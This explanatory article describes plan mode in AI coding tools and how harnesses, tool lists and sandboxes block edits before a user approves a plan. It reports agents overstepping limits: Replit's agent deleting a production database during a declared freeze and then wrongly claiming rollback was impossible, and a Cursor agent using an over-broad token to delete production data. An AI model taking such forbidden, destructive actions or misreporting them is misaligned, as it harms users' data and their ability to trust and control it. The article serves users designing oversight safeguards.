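# Plan mode: having an AI coding agent explore read-only before it may change code

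## What plan mode is and how a coding agent changes code

Plan mode is a setting in AI coding tools that splits a programming job into two phases. In the first phase, the AI system reads the code and writes a plan, and the tool blocks it from editing the code. Once the user approves the plan, the AI system makes the edits in the second phase. The user can therefore object to the approach before any file has changed. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI both have such a mode. So does Copilot in Microsoft Excel, where the plan is for changes to a workbook instead of source code.

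### The loop inside a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase (the files that make up a program) by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. The model itself only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a command. An ordinary program called the harness offers the model a set of tools, carries out or refuses its calls, and communicates with the user. A tool call is a structured request from the model that contains the name of a tool, such as "read" or "write", and the inputs that tool needs, such as a file's path and its new contents.

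*Plan Mode*, a chapter of a tutorial in which readers build a small coding agent, gives the loop in code. It runs as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, with a description of each available tool.
2. The model replies. A reply in plain text ends the loop. Otherwise the reply contains one or more tool calls.
3. The harness runs each tool, adds the results to the conversation and returns to step 1.

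Unless the harness adds a pause, the model doesn't wait for a person at any step. It can read a file, rewrite it and run the tests "in a single uninterrupted loop", as the tutorial puts it. If it has misunderstood the request, the files have already changed by the time the user finds out.

Every edit made with these tools must pass through the harness, so the harness is the natural place to enforce rules about edits. In the tutorial's agent, if the model calls "write" during planning, the harness writes nothing to disk and returns an error that the tool is not available in planning mode. The model receives the error like any other tool result, and the loop continues.

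Users can also ask the model not to edit. Sawers (2025), in *From vibe coding to vibe planning*, quotes Wilfred Kasekende, a chief technology officer who used to begin or end his requests to Claude Code with "Do not code, just make suggestions." Kasekende reports that this generally worked, though the answers varied in format and length. But it only works if the model follows the instruction. A harness can block edits even when the model attempts them, although harnesses differ in how much they block.

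### Two phases with an approval between them

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, a Microsoft study of planning in spreadsheets by Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), describes plan mode as a feature that lets users keep control of an agent by developing a plan with it before it carries out the task. This works as a safeguard only if the agent cannot edit while it plans and the restriction lasts until the user decides to end it. That decision is plan approval, a single answer that accepts the whole plan and lets the agent start editing.

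The read-only restriction usually has a small exception so that the agent can write its plan to a text file, called a plan file. Gemini CLI, for example, cannot modify any files in plan mode "except for its own internal plans", according to *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026). Some tools also let the agent run shell commands while it plans, so although the phase is intended to be read-only, some actions in it may not be.

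In the tutorial's short trace, the user asks the agent to copy src.txt to dst.txt. During the planning phase, the harness offers the model two tools, one for reading files and one, exit_plan, for announcing that the plan is ready. The model reads src.txt and replies with a one-sentence plan. The user approves, and the program adds the message "Approved. Go ahead." to the conversation. The harness then restarts the loop with all the tools available, and the model's "write" call creates dst.txt. If the user had rejected the plan, the program would have added the user's objections to the conversation and run the planning phase again.

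The model calls the exit_plan tool to signal that its plan is finished. The tool does not change any code. It exists because a planning phase has no obvious end. A model with search tools can nearly always find more to search for, and when it does stop to write text, the harness cannot easily distinguish a finished plan from an interim remark. After the call, the conversation carries over into the editing phase, so the model starts editing with everything it read while planning still in its context.

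### A session from request to approval

In an invented example, a small web shop keeps its login sessions in cookies, small pieces of data that a customer's browser stores and sends back with each request. The shop's developer wants to move the sessions into a database table so that the server holds the record of who is logged in. Twelve files are relevant to the change. Running the project's test command resets the local database, which is the copy on the developer's machine.

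The developer uses Claude Code. The shop and its code are made up, but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documents the controls.

1. **Request.** The developer presses Shift+Tab until the status bar shows that plan mode is on, and types: "Move login sessions from cookies to a database table." Putting /plan in front of the request would have the same effect.
2. **Exploration.** The model calls a search tool to find where the code sets or reads the session cookie. The harness runs the search and returns the matches. The model then reads the files, follows the functions they use into other files, and arrives at the twelve.
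3. **Questions.** The code does not settle how long a session in the new table should last, so the agent asks. The developer picks one of the answers on offer.
4. **Plan.** The agent writes down what it intends to do: the columns of the new table, the files it will change and in what order, and how it will check the result.
5. **Decision.** Claude Code shows the plan and offers three choices. "Yes, and use auto mode" approves it and lets the agent proceed without routine questions. "Yes, manually approve edits" also approves it, but the developer then reviews each edit. "No, keep planning" leaves the agent in plan mode, and the developer tells it what to change.

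All twelve files stay unchanged until the developer picks one of the first two answers. The developer can also press Ctrl+G to edit the plan in a text editor, which is quicker than explaining a small correction in the chat. Pressing Shift+Tab again leaves plan mode without approving a plan. Asking the agent in the chat to change its mode has no effect, so only the user can switch modes.

Other tools keep roughly this order and vary the details. In Kumar and colleagues' example session for their Excel prototype, a user asks for a household budget. The agent asks about the period and the sources of income, and the user answers most of its questions but skips one about charts. She then edits the agent's plan, deleting a category for debt payments and asking for a spending chart after all. She has the agent carry out the plan only as far as step 4, checks the workbook, and lets the agent finish.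 According to the study, most popular tools with a plan mode did not offer this kind of partial approval in June 2026. It suits a spreadsheet because the user can already tell from a half-finished budget whether the work is going the right way, whereas making only half of the web shop's change might leave customers unable to log in.

### Plan approval compared with action approval

Coding agents also had, and still have, action approval, which keeps the user in charge by having them decide separately on each edit or command. In Claude Code, a setting called the permission mode determines which tool calls run without asking the user. According to Anthropic, in Manual mode the agent may read freely, but Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network.

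Both kinds of approval stop edits that the user has not agreed to, but a plan lets the user judge the whole approach rather than one edit at a time. Suppose the web shop's agent plans to keep the cookies and copy their contents into the new table, which is not what the developer wants. Under action approval, the developer sees a series of edits that are each reasonable on their own, and may not recognise the pattern until the fourth, when three files have already changed. In a plan, the same approach takes up a line or two, and the developer can reject it with nothing to undo.

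Plan approval has the opposite weakness, because the user approves the edits before they exist. The agent can follow a correct plan to replace the cookie check in a certain file and still make a mistake in the new code. The developer would have had a chance to see that mistake if asked to approve that particular edit. If all twelve files need changes, the user has to answer at least twelve questions under action approval, and more if the agent returns to a file or runs commands in between, but only one for each version of the plan under plan approval.

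A user can combine plan approval with action approval. With the second option in Claude Code's menu, the user approves the approach first and then each edit. Action approval can also occur during planning, when the agent tries to run a command that the harness does not recognise as harmless.

Many users now start a session in which they approve neither a plan nor individual changes. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, Claude Code starts by default in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Enterprise subscriptions start in Manual mode. A developer on a Team subscription who types the web shop request into a new session with default settings will ordinarily get edits without having approved anything, and has to choose plan mode to review a plan first.

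### When the tools gained plan modes

Claude Code's plan mode dates from June 2025, but it has no official launch date. It first appears in Anthropic's changelog on 24 June, under version 1.0.33, as "Improvements to plan mode", so the feature must have existed already. A month later, Sawers wrote that version 1.0.16 introduced it. The changelog has no entry for that version, but the nearest entries, 1.0.11 and 1.0.17, are dated 4 June and 9 June, so plan mode most likely launched in the first days of June.

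Replit, a company whose agent builds and hosts web applications, promised a similar mode in July 2025, after the agent had deleted a customer's production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company was working on a "planning/chat-only mode". The mode arrived on 5 September 2025, the date of its changelog entry (Replit, 2025), though accounts of that July can give the impression that it already existed. In the version described in Replit's *Plan Mode*, the user reviews a list of tasks and clicks "Start building", which both approves the plan and switches the agent to its Build mode.

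Continue, another coding assistant, launched a plan mode the same summer. Its head of developer experience, Brian Douglas, quoted by Sawers, placed the mode between a chat in which the model has no tools and an agent that has all of them. Continue's *Plan Mode* describes an agent that can see everything the full agent sees but has read-only access.

Google announced plan mode for Gemini CLI on 11 March 2026 and enabled it by default, which means every user can switch to it. A session starts in plan mode only if the user changes a setting, as Kipruto and colleagues explain.

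Excel followed with a plan mode within weeks. Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026), published on 28 April, lists it among Copilot's new features, and Kumar and colleagues confirm that the mode they had prototyped is now part of the product. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, Copilot edits the workbook directly by default, and the user can select plan mode or a chat mode instead.

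Replit has moved away from a separate mode. Replit's *plan vs build mode*, which is newer than its description of the "Start building" button, presents planning as something the agent often proposes by itself, "without a separate mode". Users who want only a plan should say so and ask the agent to wait before implementing. As described, the pause depends on an instruction to the model, much like Kasekende's sentence, so it would be unwise to assume that the harness blocks edits while the agent waits.

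### Planning without a read-only phase

Evidence about plan mode is hard to identify because the word "planning" has more than one meaning. In research on language models, it often means that the model breaks a task into steps and updates the list while it edits, without a read-only phase first or anyone's approval. Kumar and colleagues distinguish planning together with the user from "non-collaborative planning by the LLM itself", which they note can also improve performance on coding tasks. Such an improvement may come from the model having its steps written down, so it does not show that holding back edits or having a person review the plan helps.

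Claude Code has both plan mode and other planning features. On 30 April 2025, more than a month before plan mode probably arrived, Anthropic gave the model a to-do list to help it "stay on track and be more organized". Earlier that month, it told users that they could have Claude make a plan by writing "think" in a request. Neither of these features required the user's approval before an edit.

Product names don't reliably show whether a tool has a plan mode. Claude for Excel, a separate Anthropic product, can present a "plan" within a reply, but Kumar and colleagues point out that the agent decides whether to do so and that the plan does not persist afterwards. Excel Copilot's chat mode does not edit the workbook, but it is not built around a plan for the user to approve. For any study or product that mentions planning, it is worth checking whether the agent could edit while writing the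 plan and whether a person had to accept the plan before the edits began.

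## Deciding whether to make the agent plan first

Plan mode makes the user wait for a plan and then read it, so it has to prevent enough harm to justify that time. Holding back edits until the user approves the plan can reduce harm in four ways, each of which fails in some circumstances.

### Four ways a plan can prevent harm

An agent can misunderstand a request, and a plan lets the user find out before any file has changed. Before Replit's agent had a plan mode, some users found that it treated questions as instructions. Sawers (2025), in *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode*, quotes one who would ask "How can we do this" and see the agent start building without answering. For less obvious misunderstandings, Gemini CLI gives the agent a tool called ask_user, which pauses the research and asks the user a question. Kipruto and colleagues present it as an alternative to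 guessing what the user meant.

A plan that only repeats the words of the request won't reveal that the agent misread it. Suppose the web shop's developer writes "login sessions", meaning only customers' sessions, but the agent includes staff sessions too. A plan that begins "Move login sessions to a new table" fits both readings, so the developer will approve it. Sometimes users also can't work out what they want from a plan and need to see a version running first.

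Later edits often depend on earlier ones, so an early mistake can spread. If the agent designs the shop's new table with one row per customer, a customer who logs in on a phone will lose the session on their laptop. Once the agent has written code for that table in twelve files, the developer has to correct all twelve. In a plan, the developer would only have to correct the line about the table's columns.

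This protection covers only mistakes that are visible in the plan. The agent can have a sound plan, make an error in the first file it edits, and base its edits to the other eleven on that error. It can also miss a thirteenth file that reads the cookie during its search, then work through an incomplete list that the developer has approved. IndyDevDan, a developer whose video on plan mode Sawers discusses, would go straight from plan to edits only for small and medium-sized changes. For larger ones, he has the agent write a detailed specification in between, which shows the user more of its decisions but also gives the user more to read.

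A plan that lists the files and systems the agent will touch lets the user question any that seem out of place, such as payment code. Replit advises users to state in the request what should stay unchanged, and then to check the plan's scope against that.

The list is less useful when a name in it does not show what it refers to. Programs commonly find their database through a setting such as DATABASE_URL, whose value is stored outside the code. A plan to "update the database at DATABASE_URL" looks the same whether the setting points to a test copy on the developer's machine or to the live shop's database.

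**Irreversible steps.** Some steps destroy data that nobody can easily restore. The user needs to see those steps before they run, but they can look routine. Replit's *Production databases* warns that if a user renames a column and does not confirm that it is a rename, publishing the app drops the column's data. *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, by the database tool company Prisma, describes a similar risk with "db push" commands, which change a database to match the structure recorded in the code. Their makers intend them for development because they delete any data that no longer fits, but Prisma thinks an agent can easily mistake them for a good way to update a live database.

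An irreversible step can run during planning. To work out a migration (a scripted change to a database's structure), some versions of Prisma's tool use a scratch database, which the tool wipes without asking at the start of every run. If someone has set the live database's address as the scratch database's address, working out the migration erases the live data. Prisma describes this as a real danger and cites a developer who, in late July 2026, found every table of a live database empty ten minutes into an agent session. Prisma has a commercial reason to tell the story, since its newest version doesn't need a scratch database, but the mechanism is clear.

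Finally, the agent might not decide on a destructive step until after the user has approved the plan, or there might never have been a plan. The best-known example happened on Replit in July 2025.

### The Replit database deletion

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies, was building an app on Replit by describing what he wanted in chat. He posted his progress on X. By the ninth day, 18 July, the app's database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*.

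Lemkin had forbidden changes in several ways. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the agent's instruction file, replit.md, prohibited changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change before implementing it. Lemkin had also declared a "code and action freeze". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the wording "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and connects them with the freeze. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin's remark about the eleven warnings instead follows a complaint that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, so it is unclear which prohibition he had repeated. Either way, the prohibitions were text for the model to read, and SaaStr found that Replit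 offered no way to enforce a freeze.

The agent queried the database during the freeze and got empty results. It then ran "npm run db:push" without asking. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had "panicked" and deleted the entire production database, which held the live data. It also told him that he couldn't roll the project back to an earlier saved state because it had destroyed all versions of the database.

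That was wrong, as Lemkin posted on 19 July that the rollback had worked. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Sawers writes that Replit restored it, but both accounts agree that the data came back. According to heise online, Lemkin told his followers that the app was a demo, though with real data in it, and estimated that he had lost around 100 hours of work. He kept using Replit, and on 20 July he wrote that the agent had broken a freeze again, within seconds of his posting that freezes were impossible to enforce.

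The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Lemkin published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events, and calls "production" a rather grand term for a quickly built pet project. Much of what the press reported about causes comes from the agent's answers to Lemkin's questions. Those answers are poor evidence, because the agent was wrong about the rollback and said it had destroyed "months of work" when the app was only days old. If the database already looked empty before the agent ran the command, as its explanation suggests, an earlier step may have removed the data, or the queries may have failed for some other reason. But Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and called this "unacceptable".

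Masad announced several changes on 20 July:

- Replit would automatically give each app separate databases for development and production. heise online describes a beta version that Replit expected to extend to all apps within weeks.
- The agent would get access to Replit's internal documentation. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports Masad's explanation that it had lacked "the proper internal docs".
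- Replit would improve its rollback system and build staging environments, where users can try a change before it goes live.
- Replit would add the planning mode that it eventually released in September.

Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV.

### Whether plan mode would have prevented it

Plan mode would have stopped the "db:push" command on 18 July if the harness had kept the agent in that mode and blocked every command that could change data. Replit's *Plan Mode* describes a way to ask questions and plan without modifying the project's code or data, which is close to what Lemkin wanted from his freeze.

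But Lemkin would have had to switch it on in the middle of his project, and for some time after the mode's release that could fail. Replit's changelog for April 2026 lists a fix for a bug where switching modes after the first message silently did nothing. A user in Lemkin's position might have believed the freeze was finally in force when it was not.

A freeze also has to end before work can continue. Once Lemkin approved a plan, the agent would have regained its full set of tools and could have reached the live data. The agent ran the command in response to an unexpected query result, so a plan written beforehand would probably not have mentioned it. Even if it had, Lemkin might well have approved a step that appeared to affect only test data, because SaaStr admits it never imagined that the preview and development databases were "the same single database". SaaStr welcomed the planned mode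 as a way to keep asking questions during a freeze, but doubted that it would "truly enforce code freezes".

Separate databases would have protected the live records in both phases, because the same command, run for the same bad reason, would have damaged only a development copy. The separation also requires separate credentials, the passwords or tokens that let a program connect to a system. If the agent's session has no credentials that can write to the live database, the agent can't change that data, whatever it plans or reasons and whether or not the user is paying attention. This safeguard was missing when the data was deleted, and plan mode would have been a useful addition. SaaStr ranks the shared database as the biggest issue. Separate credentials would not have stopped the agent from changing code during the freeze, but an enforced read-only mode would have.

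Replit now largely follows this recommendation. According to *Production databases*, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the development database's structure reach production only when the user publishes the app. Before that happens, Replit flags changes that could remove data, and the user must approve them. The restriction applies to the database Replit manages, so a developer who has connected the app to an outside database should check separately what the agent can do there.

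An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, shows why the credentials matter as well as the databases. On 24 April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor was working in PocketOS's staging environment, away from the live system, when it hit a credentials problem. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports, from the founder's account, that the agent tried to solve the problem itself with a token meant for a limited function. The token gave broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud provider. One call deleted a storage volume containing the production data and its backups, and the most recent remaining restore point was months old. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some customers could not find records for people who had arrived to collect their cars. As at Replit, the agent improvised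 after an unexpected obstacle, so reviewing a plan at the start would probably not have helped, but limiting the token to its intended function would have.

### A rule for deciding

For an ordinary task, the choice depends on how much time and money a wrong approach would waste and how much planning would take. Let p be the chance that the agent takes a wrong approach, c the share of wrong approaches that the user catches by reviewing the plan, W the loss from a wrong approach that reaches editing, and P the time and money spent on planning, including waiting for the plan and reading it.

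If the agent starts editing at once, the expected cost of a wrong approach is p × W. If it plans first, the user pays P every time and still misses a share of 1 − c, so the expected cost is P + p × (1 − c) × W. The second figure is lower, and planning first is worthwhile, when

p × c × W > P.

The rule treats correcting a plan as taking almost no effort. It also leaves out any improvement in the agent's work from writing the plan, so it can understate the benefit of planning.

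Three invented cases illustrate the rule. In the refactor, a reorganisation of existing code, the web shop moves its sessions across twelve files. The one-line fix corrects a misspelt word on the login page. In the data-loss case, the developer asks the agent to clear out old accounts and gives it access to the live database. A mistake there would take 40 hours (2,400 minutes) to repair. Planning takes three minutes in each case.

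| Invented case | p | c | W in minutes | p × c × W | Plan first at P = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refactor | 0.2 | 0.6 | 60 | 7.2 | Yes |
| One-line fix | 0.03 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.09 | No |
| Rare data loss | 0.01 | 0.6 | 2,400 | 14.4 | Yes |

For the refactor, planning saves 4.2 minutes on average. Four times out of five, the agent would have chosen a sound approach anyway and the developer wastes three minutes, but the fifth case saves more time than the other four lose. Planning stops being worthwhile if the chance of a wrong approach falls below about 8%, as it might in a codebase where the agent has already made several similar changes.

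Planning the spelling correction saves about five seconds. The developer would spend that long reading a one-sentence plan, even if the agent produced it instantly.

Deleting old accounts, the data-loss case, is the least likely to go wrong, but a mistake there would do the most damage, so it justifies the most planning, up to 14 minutes. Replit advises users to describe a small, well-defined fix directly and to review a plan first for larger work. This advice suits the spelling correction and the refactor, but a user who judges size by the amount of code would wrongly skip the plan for the deletion, which may take only a single command.

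The least reliable figure in that case is c, because a value of 0.6 assumes that the dangerous step appears in the plan and looks dangerous there. If the agent adds the step only after the user approves the plan, as seems to have happened at Replit and PocketOS, c is close to zero and so is the benefit of planning. Planning that takes three minutes is still worthwhile if the user would catch one such mistake in eight.

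Even with c at 0.6, the mistakes that the user misses take an average of 9.6 minutes per task to repair, more than three times as long as the planning. Removing the agent's access to the live database reduces the expected loss further. If the worst outcome is then half an hour spent rebuilding a test copy, W falls from 2,400 to 30, and p × c × W falls to 0.18 minutes. That risk alone no longer justifies three minutes of planning, though the task may have other risks that do. It makes sense to restrict the credentials first and then apply the rule to whatever risk is left. Lemkin came to a similar view a few days after the deletion when, according to heise online, he advised users to be completely sure which data an agent can touch, because it will touch that data.

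Nobody knows these numbers precisely before starting a task, and it is also uncertain how well people catch faults in plans. So the rule is most useful when one side is many times larger than the other, as with the spelling correction. An average can also mislead when a loss would be ruinous. For a shop that would close if it lost its orders, 40 hours of repair work understates the loss.

### Risks that planning leaves as they were

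The rule counts only wrong approaches, not bugs the agent writes while carrying out a good plan. The developer still has to find those bugs by testing or by reading the changed code.

Planning also adds little protection for files that the developer can already restore. Version control software, such as Git, keeps earlier versions of a project's files. If the developer saves a version before the agent starts, a few commands will restore all twelve files, and a wrong approach wastes only the time until somebody notices it. If that takes ten minutes instead of the sixty in the table, the benefit of planning the refactor is 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2 minutes, less than the three minutes that planning takes. The developer then does better to let the agent try without a plan and discard the result if it is bad.

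Git does not restore a database or recall an email. Some platforms save more than files. Even before the incident, Replit promised in its documentation, as quoted by The Stack, that a rollback would also reverse database changes in the development environment. If the user has a tested way to restore the data, W is lower for database work too. It stays high for a message already sent to every customer, or for a live database whose only backups are on a volume the agent can delete.

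## Blocking edits during planning

A tool can block edits during planning in four ways: telling the model in the prompt not to make them, leaving editing tools off the list that the harness offers, having the harness check each tool call, and running commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what they can write to or connect to. Toolmakers describe all four as "read-only", although they fail in different circumstances.

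### Four places to stop an edit

Suppose the web shop's agent is in plan mode and opens session.js, the file that checks the session cookie. The model should describe the necessary change in its plan, but instead it produces a call to the edit tool with new code for the file.

If the only block is an instruction in the prompt, session.js changes, because the harness carries out the edit call like any other. As with Kasekende's requests not to code, the block works only if the model follows the instruction. The model may not follow it if, after a long exploration, the instruction is far back in the conversation, or if a later message from the user looks like an order to begin. But an instruction can draw distinctions that are hard to program, such as letting the agent try a build but not apply a migration.

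If the harness leaves the edit tool out of the list of tools, the model is unlikely to call it, because it has no description of it. If the model calls it anyway, the harness has to refuse, as the tutorial's harness does. This block also works only if none of the remaining tools can change code, and an unrestricted shell tool can.

Alternatively, the edit tool can stay on the list while the harness checks each call. If the agent tries to edit session.js in plan mode, the harness returns an error because session.js is not the plan file. It lets the agent use the same tool to edit the plan file. For this to work, the harness must track the current mode correctly, recognise every call that could change code, and keep the check on regardless of the user's other settings.

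A sandbox stops the edit at a lower level. The harness starts a program to write the new code, but when the program tries to open session.js for writing, the operating system blocks it. The harness doesn't have to predict what the program will do, because the limit applies to anything that runs inside the sandbox. But this works only if the operating system's sandboxing features are present and working, the list of writable locations is right, and the harness starts the program inside the sandbox. A limit on writing to the local disk also doesn't protect other computers, so network access needs its own limit.

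A tool can combine several of these blocks. OpenDev, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, has five layers of protection: instructions in the prompt, restricted tool lists, an approval system, checks inside the tools, and user-written scripts that can refuse a call (Bui, 2026, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*). None of these is an operating-system sandbox. Bui intends the other four layers to keep working if any one fails. That holds only if no single setting turns off several layers at once, and Claude Code has a setting that removes the harness's block and leaves only the instruction.

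### What stops an edit in Claude Code

In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), the software developer Armin Ronacher, who didn't use plan mode himself, examines Claude Code's implementation as of December 2025. He found that plan mode was mainly text, though he had assumed that it made the tools read-only.

When a session entered plan mode, Claude Code added a message to the conversation with instructions not to edit anything except the plan file and not to run any tool that could change the system. It added reminders as the conversation went on. The tools for writing files were still on the model's tool list, and the model seemed to edit its plan file with the ordinary edit tool. "There is no other enforcement from what I can tell," Ronacher wrote.

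According to Anthropic's September 2026 documentation, by contrast, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves a plan, except in sessions where bypass permissions is available. This permission mode runs nearly everything without asking. In those sessions, the model still receives the instruction to plan without editing, but Claude Code does not enforce it, so any edit the model attempts runs without a prompt.

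Ronacher may have been looking at that exception. He writes that he has always used YOLO mode, which gives the agent all permissions, but he doesn't say which mode he had on during the inspection, so this explanation is an inference. He also recalls that plan mode at first did not carry over all his permissions and asked for approval "all the time". This supports the explanation, since the harness was evidently checking at least some calls at that stage, and the requests would have stopped once plan mode did carry over his permissions.

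Anthropic may also have strengthened the block in the nine months between the inspection and the documentation. The edit tool's presence on the list doesn't settle whether the harness blocked source code edits, because a harness that checks each call can allow the tool for the plan file and block it for everything else. Ronacher studied the prompts and tools but does not report testing whether the harness blocked the model's attempts to edit source code.

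Anthropic's exception currently applies whenever bypass permissions is available, even if it isn't on. The start-up option `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions` only adds it to the modes that the user can reach with Shift+Tab. If the web shop's developer starts Claude Code with that option and then selects plan mode, the status bar shows that plan mode is on, but only the instruction protects the twelve files.

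The developer can check whether a session has bypass permissions before typing a request. In the terminal version, bypass permissions comes directly after plan mode in the cycle, so one more press of Shift+Tab shows "bypass permissions on" if the session has it. Further presses lead back to plan mode, but without the block on edits. To get the block back, the developer has to start a new session without the bypass option and without a setting that makes bypass permissions the default. Administrators can also disable bypass permissions centrally for everyone in an organisation.

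Users can forbid particular tools or commands with deny rules, which apply in every mode, even in a session with bypass permissions available. A deny rule against the edit tool is a poor substitute for plan mode's own block, though, because it would stay in force after the user approves a plan and block the approved work.

### Two redesigns that split planning from editing

OpenDev originally had a mode switch. The model had separate tools to enter plan mode, leave it, create a plan and edit a plan. According to Bui, the agent sometimes failed to leave, and the session stayed read-only until somebody intervened. This is safer than an unwanted edit because it wastes time but doesn't damage code. However, it makes the mode unpleasant to use.

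Bui replaced the switch with a subagent, a separate agent that the main agent starts for one job and that has its own conversation and tool list. The process now runs like this:

1. The user types /plan, or the harness detects from the wording of a request that the user wants a plan.
2. The main agent starts the Planner subagent, whose tool list contains only tools for reading and searching.
3. The Planner explores the code and writes a plan to a file in a scratch directory. The plan has seven parts, among them the files to modify, the steps, the risks and the criteria for checking the result.
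4. The main agent shows the plan to the user, who approves it or asks for a revision.
5. After approval, the main agent carries out the steps with its full set of tools.

Planning ends when the Planner finishes, so there is no mode for the agent to get stuck in. The main agent also needs one planning tool instead of four, and the Planner can run alongside other subagents.

Bui argues that this removes the possibility of write attempts during planning, because the model never sees a tool that it cannot use. That slightly overstates the case, since the Planner writes its plan to a file and so must have at least one narrow way to write. More importantly, the main agent always keeps its editing tools, so the Planner's short tool list can't stop it from editing without calling the Planner, or before it has shown the user the plan.

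The first of these can happen because of how a user phrases a request. Bui gives "design", "architect" and "plan" as examples of words that trigger planning, and requests without such words go straight to normal work. The web shop developer's request, "Move login sessions from cookies to a database table", contains none of them, so in OpenDev the developer should type /plan and not rely on the detection.

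Microsoft's Excel prototype had the opposite problem from OpenDev's. Kumar and colleagues began with a single agent that had instructions for both planning and editing. In early experiments, it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while planning, or to rewrite the plan while carrying it out.

The team split the agent into a Plan agent and an Act agent. The Plan agent has a tool for displaying a plan, but no instructions or tools for editing the spreadsheet. The Act agent can edit the spreadsheet. It can also read the plan and mark steps as pending, in progress or done, but it has no tool for replacing the plan. Both agents share one conversation history, so the Act agent starts with everything that the user and the Plan agent discussed.

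In Excel, the user's click determines which agent is active, so the agent that can edit isn't running while the user is planning. This avoids a gap in OpenDev, where the agent that can edit also starts the planning and presents the result.

Neither team reported how often its old version had failed more precisely than "sometimes", and newer models may make these mistakes less often. Still, the two teams had different products and different faults to fix, and both chose to give the planner a tool list without editing tools. The Excel experience is also direct evidence that a model can attempt an edit despite instructions for the planning phase.

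### The read-only sandbox in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can have the operating system enforce read-only access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which limits what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex stops to ask the user before going beyond those limits.

Codex has three common sandbox modes. In "read-only", it can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or to run commands. In "workspace-write", it can also edit files in the project and run routine commands there. In "danger-full-access", it has no sandbox. The sandbox limits apply both to Codex's built-in file operations and to programs it starts, such as Git or a test runner.

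OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains how each operating system enforces Codex's sandbox modes. On macOS, Codex runs commands under Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandboxing framework, with a profile that matches the chosen mode. On Linux, it combines bwrap (short for bubblewrap) and seccomp. Bwrap starts a program with a restricted view of the file system, in which the project can be readable but not writable. Seccomp filters the requests a program can make to the core of the operating system.

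On Linux, the protection depends partly on the installation. OpenAI advises users to install bubblewrap. Without it, Codex uses a bundled helper that needs a system feature some Linux distributions restrict, and it shows a warning at start-up if the helper can't work. The sandbox may also fail inside a container, an isolated environment in which many teams run their development tools. In that case, OpenAI advises turning off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container for isolation. The container protects the rest of the machine, but the project inside it is writable, so neither the container nor the sandbox blocks edits during planning.

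A read-only sandbox does not always keep session.js unchanged either, because the approval policy can allow exceptions. Under the "on-request" policy, Codex asks the user for approval when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. If the developer approves an edit to session.js, Codex makes it. This is intended, since an approval lets one action go beyond the sandbox. But the developer has then allowed a code change through action approval, perhaps before seeing any plan.

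Codex has an option that sends eligible approval requests to a second AI agent instead of the user, so an edit could go through during planning without any human decision.

Under the policy "never", Codex doesn't ask for approval, so nobody can approve an exception. If the sandbox is also read-only, Codex can only read files. It can describe the new code for session.js in its answer, but the developer has to change the settings before Codex can write it to disk. OpenAI lists this combination for unattended automated runs, but it also suits planning sessions where the developer wants no exceptions.

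The "never" approval setting is safe only when combined with "read-only". With "danger-full-access", it lets Codex do anything without asking, so a developer who copies one setting without the other could let Codex edit code during planning without approval.

Codex also has a newer system of settings, still in beta in July 2026, with a built-in profile named ":read-only". OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that the new profiles don't combine with the older sandbox settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains an older setting, Codex normally uses that setting and ignores the default profile. A developer could select ":read-only" as the default and still have a writable project because of a forgotten line in another file.

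### Whether /plan turns the sandbox on

Codex also has a /plan command, but it probably doesn't make the project read-only. OpenAI doesn't say so outright when describing the command.

OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* describes /plan as a way to have Codex propose a plan before work starts, and doesn't mention the sandbox. A different command, /permissions, switches between presets such as Auto and Read Only. OpenAI directs users who want to "chat or plan without making changes" to /permissions, which suggests that /plan isn't enough to prevent changes. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes plan mode as a way to gather context, ask questions and build a stronger plan, and doesn't mention blocking edits either.

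The program code also suggests this. OpenAI's *tui*, a change that added an early form of the /plan command, has the command switch what Codex calls the collaboration mode. The change doesn't modify the sandbox or the approval policy.

An early version of OpenAI's *plan prompt* also suggests that the sandbox stays at a setting that allows some writing. The prompt prohibits editing files, applying migrations and running formatters that rewrite code. It allows tests and builds that write to caches or build folders, as long as they don't change the project's tracked files. A read-only sandbox would block those writes too. OpenAI may have changed both the command and the prompt since then.

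*Planning Mode in Practice* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post, also concludes, more firmly, that the constraint exists only in the prompt and that no sandbox blocks changes. The post says, without giving figures, that the model almost always follows the instruction. It recommends working on a disposable Git branch (a separate line of versions of the project) when the stakes are high. A branch makes unwanted edits easier to discard but does not prevent them.

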